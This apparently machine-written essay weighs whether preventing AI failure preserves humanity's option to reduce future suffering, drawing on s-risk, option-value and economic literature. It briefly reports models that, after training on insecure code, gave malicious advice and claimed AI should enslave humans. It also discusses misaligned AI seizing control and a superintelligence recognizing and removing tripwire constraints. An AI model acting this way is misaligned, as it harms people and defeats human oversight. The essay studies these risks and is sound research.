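# Does preventing AI failure preserve the human option to reduce suffering later?

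## The argument and the choice it is meant to settle

Advanced artificial intelligence could shape what happens on Earth, and perhaps far beyond it, for a very long time. People who want that future to contain as little suffering as possible can try to make it less likely that humans lose control of AI, or try to make the result less terrible if they do. Money and skilled researchers are scarce, so anyone who funds or does this work has to decide how much to put into each approach. One argument for putting control first is that it also provides some of the benefit of the second approach, because humans who stay in charge can still find suffering and reduce it later. That may be right, but human control alone is not enough to ensure it.

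### Two kinds of work

AI failure is the outcome in which humans permanently lose control of the future to advanced AI whose goals nobody intended. Human control means that people can still decide and change what advanced AI and civilization do, through whatever institutions they have, good or bad. A world under a cruel government counts as human control as long as people could change course. Prevention is work that lowers the probability of AI failure, and softening is work that lowers the suffering an AI failure would cause. The severity of an outcome is the amount of suffering it contains.

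The Alignment Project, a British government grant program, is a clear example of work on preventing AI failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants and brought the total funding to £27 million. UK AISI defines alignment as developing AI systems that operate according to people's goals, without unintended or harmful behavior, and that stay under human oversight. The stated aim is not specifically about suffering.

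The work of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, is an example of softening. Its researchers study "personas", bundles of traits so linked in a language model that training it on one can bring out the rest. In one experiment described on the center's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated matters and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) connects this kind of result to suffering. If AI systems end up misaligned, its researchers would prefer them to be indifferent to humans rather than malicious, and to stay on Earth rather than spread through space.

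The line between the two kinds of work is not always sharp. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, expect that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce the risks of both existential catastrophe and vast suffering. Still, a fair test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the work would be pointless if AI failure were certain, which is true of the British grants but not of the persona work.

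### Why AI might cause suffering on a vast scale

The Center on Long-Term Risk is most concerned about AI causing enormous suffering through malice. But an AI could also cause it through indifference, as Gloor (2016) describes in *Suffering-focused AI safety*. A powerful AI with almost any goal gains from more resources, and most resources lie in space. To gather and use them, it would build factories, supercomputers and colonization machinery, and it would need many subordinate programs to act as workers and scientists. Some of these programs might be able to suffer. Evolution has produced plenty of sentient minds, which Gloor takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also produce a capacity for suffering. An AI with no preference against suffering would create such minds for the slightest gain. For research, it might also run detailed simulations of evolution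 that contain sentient creatures, or it might fight other AIs for territory.

All of this is conjecture, and whether software can suffer is disputed. But there are so many possible minds that even a small probability of their suffering matters. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, argues that even a credence of 5% or lower in digital sentience has a large effect on expected value.

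An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything on Earth so far. A future with that much suffering need not be miserable overall. Gloor's example is a vast population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Plenty of people would call that a very good future, but it may appall someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, more weight than creating happiness. The staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, put their own version mildly on its *About us* page, where they write that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially when it is extreme. The choice between prevention and softening matters most to people with such views, but people without them can also want less torture in the future.

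### From human survival to human control

Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open because whoever makes it later may know more or choose better. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied the idea to humanity's aims as a whole. Bostrom pointed out that even if a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant humanity any future it wished for, people could still choose badly, by picking a future that only looked best at the time. If humanity is that uncertain about what is worth wanting, there is great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, its ability to recognize value and steer the future accordingly. This requires avoiding existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development.

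Bostrom argued that humanity should aim for more than survival. The state to aim for has far greater knowledge and sounder judgment than today's, far better global coordination, more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted along the way. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes "flawed realization", in which civilization reaches its full technological powers but in a dismally flawed way that nobody can put right. Avoiding existential catastrophe therefore includes avoiding futures in which people survive but cannot fix what is wrong. Preventing AI failure does not include this, so anyone who applies the argument to AI failure has to add that condition separately.

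The philosopher William MacAskill gave a starker version in 2014, quoted in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019). He writes that a surviving humanity always has "the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", or, more realistically, of considerably reducing its population, whereas extinct humans cannot decide to come back. This should persuade even people who suspect that extinction would be for the best to wait while humanity engages in moral reflection, the careful deliberation through which people may revise their values before acting on them. That reflection might show that their suspicion was wrong.

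Gloor's institute had begun by asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for people trying to reduce suffering. Gloor came to think this question less important than it had seemed, because AI safety has many parts and suffering reducers could pick the ones that best served their aim. Gloor's 2016 paper proposed "fail-safe" measures, which make an AI cause less suffering if control fails. Engineers use the term in much the same way. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, an essay on the s-risks.org site, gives the example of a fire suppression system, which only limits the damage from one type of failure. For AI, Gloor suggested a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal does not meet certain safety criteria. The essay also describes a tripwire, a fake but tempting chance to gain power by extortion, which shuts the AI down if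 the AI tries to use it.

Gloor argued for such measures on the grounds that avoiding a set of very bad outcomes might be much easier than achieving one very good one. None of these measures is close to a finished tool. Gloor also warned in the essay that an AI would by default want to remove constraints that interfere with its goals, and that a superintelligent one could probably recognize any tripwire humans design.

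### An AI failure is not just extinction

Bostrom's and MacAskill's arguments mostly compare a future in which humanity survives with one in which it doesn't. After a pandemic that killed everyone, nobody would be left to carry suffering into space, unless another intelligent species evolved later. After an AI failure, the AI would remain and continue to act. Gloor (2018) contrasts nuclear war and biological disasters, which set technology back, with superintelligent AI, which would advance technology as far as it can go and probably colonize space in pursuit of whatever goals it had. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also think it likely that a misaligned AI would colonize space after wiping out humanity. An AI failure might not kill anyone, however. People could lose control and live on for centuries without any say over the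 future.

The option to reduce suffering later may have to achieve less when the threat is AI failure than when it is extinction. An empty universe contains no suffering, so from a suffering-focused view, human survival mostly adds some, unless humans would go on to relieve suffering that exists elsewhere. The chance to stop later has to make up for the added suffering. With AI failure, the alternative to human control may be full of suffering. Preventing the failure could then be worthwhile even if humans never used their option, because they would cause less suffering than the AI.

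That is a good reason for prevention if it is true, but it is a different argument from the one about option value. It compares how two kinds of future would turn out by default. The option-value argument depends on the further claim that people in control can learn, change their minds and do better than their default. Treating the two as one argument credits the option with benefits it does not produce.

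### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Prevention makes it more likely that humans stay in control.
2. People in control will be able to reduce suffering on a large scale.
3. They will be willing to do it.
4. Nothing will remove the option before they use it.
5. So prevention lowers the expected severity of the future as well as the probability of AI failure.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but prevention can half succeed. A near miss is an outcome in which an AI's goals are almost but not quite what its makers intended, with bad results. Gloor (2018) warns that progress in alignment could turn some ordinary failures into near misses, a few of which might be worse. Gloor's 2016 typology treats near misses separately from wholly uncontrolled AI and from AI that faithfully serves bad goals. An AI might also obey its makers perfectly, in which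 case the outcome depends heavily on who they are. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. The way to test this premise is to compare scenarios, because that shows what prevention puts in place of an AI failure.

Ability, in the second premise, requires both the technology to relieve suffering and enough coordination to use it. Historical cases show whether societies that had the means to end some cruelty could organize themselves to do so. They also bear on willingness, since they show what people did when relieving suffering required sacrifice. Surveys and experiments test willingness more directly, by asking people what they would choose or watching them choose it. Philosophical arguments address both premises, especially the objection that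 the option is missing in the futures where it is needed.

The fourth premise concerns lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically permanent. An AI failure can cause lock-in, but people can also cause it with an AI that does exactly what they intended. For example, a ruler might build an AI to enforce one set of laws forever, and nobody could change course afterwards. Studies and forecasts of lock-in estimate how likely such outcomes are and how soon they might occur.

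Premises 2 to 4 all have to hold in the same future, so moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that all three hold. Suppose, for illustration, that people in control have an 80% chance of being able to reduce suffering, a 50% chance of being willing if they are able, and an 80% chance of keeping the option long enough if they are both able and willing. The chance of all three is then 32%. The conditions matter because a society that cares about suffering may also take more trouble to keep its choices open.

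The conclusion is easy to misread, and a little algebra helps. Let *p* be the probability of AI failure, *F* the average severity of a future after AI failure, and *H* the average severity under human control. Leaving other futures aside, expected severity is

*pF* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Softening lowers *F*, while prevention lowers *p*, and each percentage point taken off *p* reduces expected suffering by one hundredth of *F* − *H*. The option-value argument is that *H* will be lower because people in control can act on what they learn, but this does not lower *F*. So prevention, like softening, can reduce expected suffering, but it does not make the AI failures that still happen any less bad, which is what softening is for. Expected-value models assign numbers to these quantities and can be used to test how large the benefit in the conclusion could be.

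### Halting or changing course

How demanding the premises are depends on what people in control would have to do. On a narrow reading, the option is a single drastic choice, either to halt expansion into space or to end civilization altogether. Brauner and Grosse-Holz confine their analysis to the choice not to colonize space and explicitly set aside the more general value of keeping options open. In their version, future people would have to judge correctly that expansion would do more harm than good, care enough to act on that judgment against strong economic incentives, and coordinate so well that not a single group set out on its own. Partial progress on these three conditions would achieve nothing.

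The broad option is to change course in any way that reduces suffering. People could ban certain uses of digital minds, accept slightly less efficient software because it is less likely to suffer, or close factory farms. They could also let expansion go ahead under rules about how settlers treat the minds they create. Few of these steps need everyone to cooperate, and most do some good even if taken late or only in part. MacAskill hints at this broad option in his remark about reducing the population, and Rozendal allows for "other significant changes" besides extinction.

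The published debate is mostly about the narrow option, which readers can easily miss. One reader of the forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* complained that people would take it for a case against preserving options in general, although it was about preventing extinction. The complaint applies even more to AI failure, because a society that would never vote to end itself, or to stay on one planet, might still pass a law against cruelty to software.

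## Philosophical arguments about who will hold the option

An option to reduce suffering, whether narrow or broad, is valuable only if someone uses it well. The main philosophical objection is that the people who would use it well will mostly have little need for it, and that they will not be in charge of the futures with the most suffering.

### Least available where most needed

The objection is that the option to reduce suffering later would exist mainly in futures with little suffering left to remove. If suffering continues on an astronomical scale, nobody has stopped it, perhaps because nobody with enough power cared, the people who cared could not coordinate, or people had already lost control. The same conditions would keep anyone from using the option. People who were wise, caring and well organized could change course if they saw a reason to, but they would probably have avoided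 the worst cruelties anyway. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point by asking why a future would be a dystopia if its inhabitants were able and motivated to reflect and coordinate. The post concludes that some effort should go into improving the future that a surviving humanity would have, and it does not argue for letting humanity die out.

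In a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, Rozendal (2019) reaches much the same view by asking what makes any option valuable. An option on an asset is worth a lot if the holder doesn't know whether they will need the asset, if losing it would be hard to reverse, and if they will later be able to choose on better information. Human civilization meets the first two conditions, because nobody knows whether it will do more good than harm and extinction is mostly irreversible. Rozendal thinks the argument is weakest on the third, the holder's ability to choose.

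To show why, Rozendal sorts possible future versions of humanity by whether they are able to change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Ability here covers both physical power and the capacity to coordinate. Rozendal's reasoning comes to this:

| | Willing to change course | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Option value exists, but the future probably looks good already | No option value: people have power without wisdom |
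| **Unable** | No option value: people mean well but lack power or coordination | No option value: people lack both |

Most of the bad futures people worry about come from a humanity that is powerful but unwise or uncoordinated, so they fall outside the top left cell. Rozendal allows for a little option value in unusual cases. A wise humanity might have good reason to think that its own extinction would be for the best, or a small group of altruists might be able to cause it without risking something worse. But they would also have to be unable to improve the future in any other way. And if a small group could end humanity for good reasons, another group could end it even when the future looked wonderful.

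The table is convincing about the worst futures but less so about the good ones. A future could look good because its people keep finding cruelties and ending them, just as a town may have few seriously ill people because its hospital is excellent. The option would then be valuable even though there was little suffering left to reduce. Estimating its value would require comparing that future with one in which the same people could not revise anything.

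Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that option value is not a separate kind of value, and that a perfect calculation of the future's expected value would already include it. They also say they counted people's general ability to learn and adapt in their separate estimate of how good a human future would be. Their conclusion that option value is fairly small therefore applies only to the narrow option and is weak evidence about the broad one.

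### The bar that future people must clear

Leaving a decision to later people makes sense only if they will decide better than people today would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge "better" by the values people today would hold after careful reflection. Later people might decide better because they have better values, understand more about the universe and what settling it would involve, or are less selfish and better coordinated.

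There is some reason to expect improvement. People today find many of their ancestors' moral views repugnant, and their ancestors would have felt the same about today's views. People in every era tend to think their own values are obviously correct, so it is sensible to expect more moral change than feels natural. Later people will probably also know far more, which could help even if their values only partly overlap with today's. Someone who cares about only one thing might get more of it by leaving the decision to knowledgeable successors who care equally about that thing and two others than by deciding alone in ignorance.

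The narrow option, however, requires future people to pass a threshold in values, understanding, unselfishness and coordination all at once. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this threshold may be quite high, though they still expect people to pass it in a "not-too-small" fraction of futures. But people with good enough values to give up settling space would probably also settle it fairly decently, so their restraint would prevent relatively little harm. Indifferent or malicious agents would do the most harm, and they would not pass the threshold.

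The threshold is lower for the broad option, because partial measures already help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves suggest that future people could avoid most suffering among sentient "tools", such as programs or robots that do their work, while keeping most of the productivity. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if suffering turned out to be very important for doing the work well. But if it is right, a society would need only mild concern to relieve a great deal of suffering, and the threshold claim is much weaker against the broad option, except where the people in charge do not care at all.

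### An example with made-up numbers

In a footnote to their article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the objection by imagining that they are uncertain about two things. Careful reflection might lead them to a disvalue-focused view, on which preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones (suffering-focused views are an example), or to a "balanced" view. The future might belong to indifferent actors, whose aims have nothing to do with human values, or to good actors, who want exactly what people today would want after reflection. They assign a 50% probability to each view and each kind of actor. The invented figures below are the net value of colonizing space.

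| View that reflection would support | Indifferent actors | Good actors, no option | Good actors, with option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If good actors discover that the disvalue-focused view is right, they stay at home, and −10 becomes 0. Indifferent actors would go ahead even if they made the same discovery, so the −100 stays the same.

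If the two uncertainties are independent, each combination of view and actors has a 25% chance, and the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. The gain is 2.5 units, whereas the −100 outcome contributes −25 to the average. On the disvalue-focused view alone, the option raises the average from −55 to −50. This reduces the expected harm by one eleventh, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the harm in place.

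The example concerns extinction, where the alternative to colonization is an empty universe worth 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give misaligned AI as an example of a bad agent, so to apply the example to AI failure, we can treat the indifferent actors as AIs that have taken control and the good actors as humans who have kept it. Preventing AI failure then moves probability from the −100 outcome to the −10 one. On the disvalue-focused view, each percentage point moved is worth 0.9 units without the option and 1 unit with it. The −100 outcome, which made the option look weak in the extinction case, is now the main reason to prevent AI failure. But nine tenths of the benefit would exist without the option, because it comes from assuming that humans would do much less harm by default.

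Humans can be indifferent too. Suppose half of human-controlled futures were as bad as AI failure, at −100, and the other half had good people in charge. Reducing the chance of AI failure by one percentage point would then be worth 0.45 units without the option to reduce suffering later and 0.5 with it. The option would add 0.05 units instead of 0.1, because humans would never use it in half of these futures.

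### Gloor's naive and non-naive versions

Gloor discusses option value in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* because some people thought it made preventing extinction a top priority for anyone with even a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views, which put great weight on bringing about very good futures. Gloor calls the simple form of their argument naive. It is roughly that our descendants will be in a much better position to decide, and if their moral reflection supports a suffering-focused view, they can stay out of space or expand with extreme care, so we would lose almost nothing by letting them choose.

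Gloor objects to advice that has people work on preventing extinction now and leave both moral philosophy and the reduction of s-risks to later generations. Under this plan, suffering-focused ethics would influence decisions "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful altruists already run the world and are willing to change their minds, a future few people worry about. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people have no control. Much of the work against those events has to happen beforehand, because it may be too late by the time wise descendants could act.

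Yet Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, and that it becomes highly relevant for anyone with a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views. One of his reasons is that some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and people could still reduce it. For example, kind and careful people can be wrong about which programs are sentient.

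Another reason is that descendants may learn something that fundamentally changes the assessment. Gloor mentions infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in a universe that may contain infinitely many beings, and anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Discoveries in these fields might show that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a greater danger than causing more of it. Humans would then be needed to prevent that suffering, so their absence would be a loss even from a suffering-focused view.

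Gloor's remaining reason is that if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflecting, the future may turn out better by the standard of those views than it looks today, presumably because those people would work to make it so. This matters a good deal to someone who might end up with an upside-focused view, but little to someone whose main worry is the 1% who suffer in an otherwise happy population.

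### When reflection starts too late

Even people of good character can miss their chance to reduce suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni writes that if humans or their successors start settling space before they have reflected together thoroughly enough, the distances between the resulting civilizations could severely limit their capacity to coordinate on reducing s-risks or on any other moral priority. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Suppose a civilization has been expanding for a thousand years when it discovers that a common kind of software suffers. It can change the law at home, but it can only send its settlements a message asking them to do the same.

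The same can happen without anyone leaving Earth. Gloor warns that people might build a definition of suffering into an AI's goals too early and leave out beings they would have come to care about on deeper reflection, such as digital minds resembling insects. The people in charge would have been able and willing to help, but they would have settled what counts as suffering before they understood it.

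DiGiovanni adds that AIs that permanently disempower humans may themselves cause s-risks. This seems to favor prevention, but DiGiovanni concludes that option value does not necessarily favor working on extinction risks from AI, because s-risks may be easier to avert than AIs' ever wanting to disempower humans, or because some people may be better suited to averting them.

DiGiovanni does rely on later generations to some extent, however. One of the guide's two approaches to s-risks is to make future people better able to use what they will know about impending dangers, for instance by promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. This approach assumes that some of them will act on that knowledge. Unlike the naive argument, it includes preparatory work, though DiGiovanni acknowledges that people still need to find out which preparations would help rather than hinder.

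### What kind of uncertainty the option can resolve

The option is worth more to people who are unsure about morality than to people who are unsure whether their descendants will be altruistic, which partly answers the main objection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make this point themselves, and their made-up numbers support it. The option would be worth 5 units instead of 2.5 if good actors were certain to be in charge and only the moral question were open, but it would be worth nothing if indifferent actors were certain to be in charge, regardless of how much they had learned about morality.

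People who are already sure that preventing suffering comes first therefore have little to gain from future moral discoveries. They can still gain from factual discoveries, especially about which beings suffer and how badly. For example, a caring society could be wrong today about whether software can suffer and get it right in two hundred years. So even people who don't doubt their own ethics have a reason to value the option, as long as whoever learns the answer will care about it.

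It also matters how much people in the future will learn. Rozendal doubts that philosophers will soon agree on how to value populations of different sizes, since every known theory has implications that a significant share of ethicists find unacceptable. Even extremely valuable information can be not worth much effort to seek if the effort is unlikely to succeed. A long period of reflection might leave people better informed but still divided into the same factions.

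### What carries over to AI failure

Most of these critics were writing about extinction. Rozendal says so, and Gloor's denial that survival preserves much option value explicitly concerns extinction risks other than AI. The forum post originally covered other existential risks too, in order to answer the claim that if people prevent lesser kinds of lock-in soon, later people can coordinate to prevent s-risks. Its author thought this might be a weird argument for anyone to make, and agreed to cut the passage after a reader questioned the terminology. That claim is quite close to the argument about AI failure, which raises the question of how the criticism applies to each of the argument's premises.

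The first premise, that prevention makes continued human control more likely, is stronger for AI failure than for risks such as pandemics. Stopping a deadly pandemic may only save humanity for an AI takeover ten years later, so critics can fairly count AI takeovers among the futures that survival makes possible. Preventing AI failure makes those futures less likely. Every part of the objection that depends on misaligned AI being in charge therefore supports prevention, except where alignment work produces a near miss instead.

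The doubts about coordination also apply to humans' ability to use the option, but they are less serious for a broad option that does not need unanimity. Humans who control advanced AI would also have its help in investigating which minds suffer and in reaching agreements. Rozendal's descendants may lack that help.

An AI that does what people want will protect digital minds only if people want that. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that humanity's abysmal treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any artificial minds that people regard mainly as tools. A technical solution to alignment would not fix this problem, and could make it worse by giving people AI that creates such minds cheaply and on command.

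The premise that nothing will remove the option before people can use it may be even weaker here than in the extinction debate. In both cases, there is a danger that settlement will come before reflection. But preventing AI failure could also give a ruler an obedient AI that can be used to lock in one set of laws.

On balance, the "least needed" objection shows that the benefit of preventing AI failure depends mostly on how humans would behave by default, and much less on the chance that they will later reconsider. It does not show that prevention is a poor way to reduce suffering.

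### Option disvalue

Two commenters on the forum post think people could do worse with the option than leave it unused. One points out that option value comes with "option disvalue", since people who keep their choices open also keep open the possibility of losing control and bringing about a worst case. The other thinks that even reflective, human-controlled futures could be terrible, because many humans have horrifying values. These people might accept enormous s-risks for enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and heretics, or care more about giving beings free will than about protecting them from harm.

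The second commenter thinks the argument works best when one's own options are at stake. An extra option normally cannot hurt a sensible person, who can always decline it. This reasoning fails when one person holds the option and another judges the result. Humanity is a very different agent from any individual trying to reduce suffering, and the commenter expects it to often choose the exact opposite of what such a person would. More reflection would not necessarily help, just as nobody would be reassured if AIs bent on filling the universe with paperclips paused to consider whether to make them green or blue.

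Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that option value can be negative, because future people may have bad values or poor judgment, but they think this is very unlikely for the narrow option. For restraint to do harm by today's standards, future people would have to give up settling space for altruistic reasons in exactly the cases where people today, on reflection, would have favored it. The broad option lacks this protection, because a society that can pass any law about digital minds can pass a cruel one. This is a drawback of moving from the narrow option to the broad one, even though the broad one is much easier to use.

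Using the option well can also remove only the suffering that would otherwise occur, while using it badly can add as much as technology allows. If a human-controlled future would contain 10 units of suffering by default, a perfect use would remove all 10. If a bad use would add 90, one bad use for every nine perfect ones would cancel the whole benefit. These numbers are only an illustration, and a future with more suffering by default would give good people more to remove.

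Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly optimistic that future agents won't use the option badly. They think these agents are very unlikely to value exactly what people today would consider bad on reflection, because only a few of the vast number of possible preferences are direct opposites. Even a paperclip-maximizing AI has no particular dislike of flourishing lives. They consider harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals a more serious danger.

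This answers worries about sadists well, but most of the commenter's examples involve no love of suffering. People who accept some torture for the sake of a magnificent civilization may hate torture but value the civilization more than avoiding it, and they might still do so after a thousand years of honest reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that their optimism is less relevant to people whose values differ greatly from everyone else's, and someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may be one of them. For such a person, the crucial question is what most people would choose after thinking hard, and answering it takes more than philosophy.

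### Can anyone tell whether it helps?

A more radical objection is that nobody can tell whether leaving control with later humans makes the future better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from the fact that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter. This "unawareness" is worse than not knowing the odds, because an ordinary expected-value calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, and here the list has large gaps. People also cannot rely on a general feeling that one strategy is better, because they have no reason to trust that the feeling accounts for the missing possibilities precisely enough.

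DiGiovanni proposes a kind of expected value that allows for unawareness, and argues that it does not let anyone rank the available strategies. Suppose the most honest estimate of how much suffering prevention avoids is a range from −40 to 60, with no good reason to favor any number within it. The range includes both benefit and harm, so it supports neither doing prevention work nor opposing it. DiGiovanni advises people who want to help everyone impartially to suspend judgment. In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated the argument in *Cluelessness* and asked for direct critiques.

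If DiGiovanni is right, keeping options open does not avoid this difficulty, even though it seems sensible when nobody knows what is best. Anyone who favors it for the sake of all sentient beings must believe that the people who later choose will, on balance, make things better for those beings, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody is in a position to judge that. One could instead value human agency for its own sake, which would be a respectable reason to prevent AI failure but not one that concerns suffering.

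The essay *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a more relaxed attitude. It argues that people can sometimes have good reasons to prefer one action for its consequences, even when their probabilities are imprecise and the action does not come out better across the whole range. It also argues that they can coherently set unawareness aside and give more weight to simple, robust arguments. This seems a reasonable way to live, but it gives only limited support to the case for preserving the option. Experience supports the simple argument that people who can correct their mistakes will correct some of them, but it also supports another simple argument, that powerful groups tend to mistreat those who cannot resist.

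Rozendal's thesis describes a thought experiment in which a dying friend is about to enter one of two hospital wards. One ward cures every patient and the other tortures them in experiments. The only clue to which is which is that someone on the staff of Ward A is a vegetarian. With an hour to decide, it seems permissible to pick either ward. Rozendal thinks the evidence about the long-term future is comparably flimsy, and that a little new information could easily turn an estimate from good to bad. Even so, Rozendal recommends acting on the best guess, because doing nothing is also a choice, and under some moral theories it would be a horrific one.

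DiGiovanni's beginner's guide had earlier offered a more hopeful answer to such worries. If the world may soon enter one of several very long-lasting states, it may be enough to foresee which is more prone to s-risks, without predicting everything that follows. AI failure and durable human control could be two such states. But comparing them still requires some idea of what each would contain, and the later argument about unawareness casts doubt on whether we have one.

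In its strongest form, the doubt applies to softening as much as to prevention, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a backup goal or a tripwire either. Someone who accepts it in this form has no reason to move money from one to the other. They might prefer to help farm animals today, because that relief is at least visible, although its effects over the next million years are just as hard to foresee.

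## Expected-value models and published estimates

Economists studied the value of keeping options open decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their models are simple enough to show what an option is worth in a given case and what must be true of the person who will use it.

### Waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain, then asked when a society should develop wild land that it could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked much the same about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both found that planners who replace each unknown with its average and ignore the chance of learning more later will make irreversible choices too often. Henry showed that this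 holds even for planners who don't mind risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, illustrate the reason with pollution. If a government cuts pollution now and later learns that a lake was never near collapse, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the lake collapses, cutting pollution later may not bring the fish back. Only the early cut leaves the government free to act on what it learns, so the early cut should be given extra value. The original results cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. Economists have since found that the rule doesn't always hold when people can choose how much to build.

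Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a numerical example of the premium. An investor can make an irreversible investment of 1 in a project that is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Investing today has an expected profit of zero. An investor who waits one period learns the project's value and invests only if it is 2, which yields a profit of 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If the investor values next period's money at 90% of today's, waiting is worth 0.45, all of which comes from information.

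Waiting can still be a mistake. If the good project is worth 4 instead of 2, investing today brings an expected profit of 1, while waiting brings a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average before discounting. An investor who values next period's money at less than two-thirds of today's should invest at once, because the delay would lose more value than the option to wait adds.

Traeger divides the value of waiting into the value of being able to act later on what one already knows and the value of learning something first. The argument for keeping humans in control of AI relies on both. People could close factory farms based on what they already know about pigs and chickens, but to protect digital minds they might first have to find out which programs can suffer. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives as time passes or comes from a separate research program. The OECD's chapter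 on the subject is more cautious, noting that gathering information can reduce uncertainty in some situations. If nobody ever finds out which programs can suffer, the part of the option that depends on that knowledge has no value, however long people stay in control.

### When somebody else makes the later choice

None of the option values in Traeger's model can be negative, because the same investor decides in the second period and still wants the same things. Fisher and Hanemann likewise assume that every later choice is the best one available.

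Suppose instead that the investor in Traeger's first example has to leave the later decision to a successor. If the successor has the same aims, the option is still worth 0.45. If the successor has no interest in the project and never invests, it is worth nothing. If the successor gains from exactly the projects that ruin the investor, they will spend the investor's money on the bad project and pass up the good one, so the option is worth −0.45. An investor who expects a successor with either the same aims or opposite ones should want the option only if the same aims are more likely. Learning doesn't remove the risk of an opposed successor and can make such a successor more harmful. Without learning, they couldn't tell the projects apart and would do no harm on average, because investing without that knowledge breaks even.

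*Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2006) studies a much milder disagreement, between a person and their later self. Many people would choose two apples in 101 days over one in 100 days, but one apple today over two tomorrow. Standard models leave out this kind of impatience. In them, the option to wait is so valuable that investors typically hold off until a project is worth at least twice its cost. Grenadier and Wang found that impatient entrepreneurs invest sooner than standard models predict if the project pays out all at once. Those who foresee their own impatience invest soonest, because they would rather give up some of the option than leave it to a later self who will misuse it.

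The result depends on how the project pays. If it brings in income over many years, the same entrepreneurs wait longer than consistent ones, because they heavily discount the income that their later selves will receive. So disagreement with later choosers sometimes makes people give up an option early, but not always. It can do so even between two versions of one entrepreneur, who have far more in common than people today have with whoever governs in three hundred years.

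For humanity, investing early might mean settling a moral question now and having AI enforce the answer forever, which would destroy the option to decide later. Distrust of future people makes that option look less valuable, and someone who distrusts them enough has a reason to want it gone.

### Three ways to improve the expected future

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, contains a formula that shows where option value belongs in the choice between prevention and softening, although the formula needs an extra term. The paper argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

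Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it. The letter *x* marks the action under consideration, and *b* marks a baseline in which one wastes the money or time. The action then improves on the baseline by

(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which Forethought calls existential impact. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. In Forethought's example, governments could form a strong world government to stop bioterrorists from wiping out humanity. This would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but the new regime would be more authoritarian and make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. The first term is then 1% of *K* and the second is −5% of *K*. Under Maxipok,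 governments should form the world government even though it makes the expected future about 4% worse.

To apply the formula to AI failure, let *P* be the probability that humans keep control and *K* the average value of the futures in which they do. This use is narrower than Forethought's, because Forethought would also count a permanent tyranny run by people as an existential catastrophe. Here, such a tyranny lowers *K* instead.

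Forethought measures value relative to a future in which catastrophe is certain. That puts catastrophe at zero whatever anyone does, so the formula has no term for softening. This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing catastrophe with a splendid future, but not for a question about how bad catastrophes are. If *C* is the value of the future after AI failure, the full improvement is

(*Px* − *Pb*)(*Kb* − *Cb*) + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*) + (1 − *Px*)(*Cx* − *Cb*).

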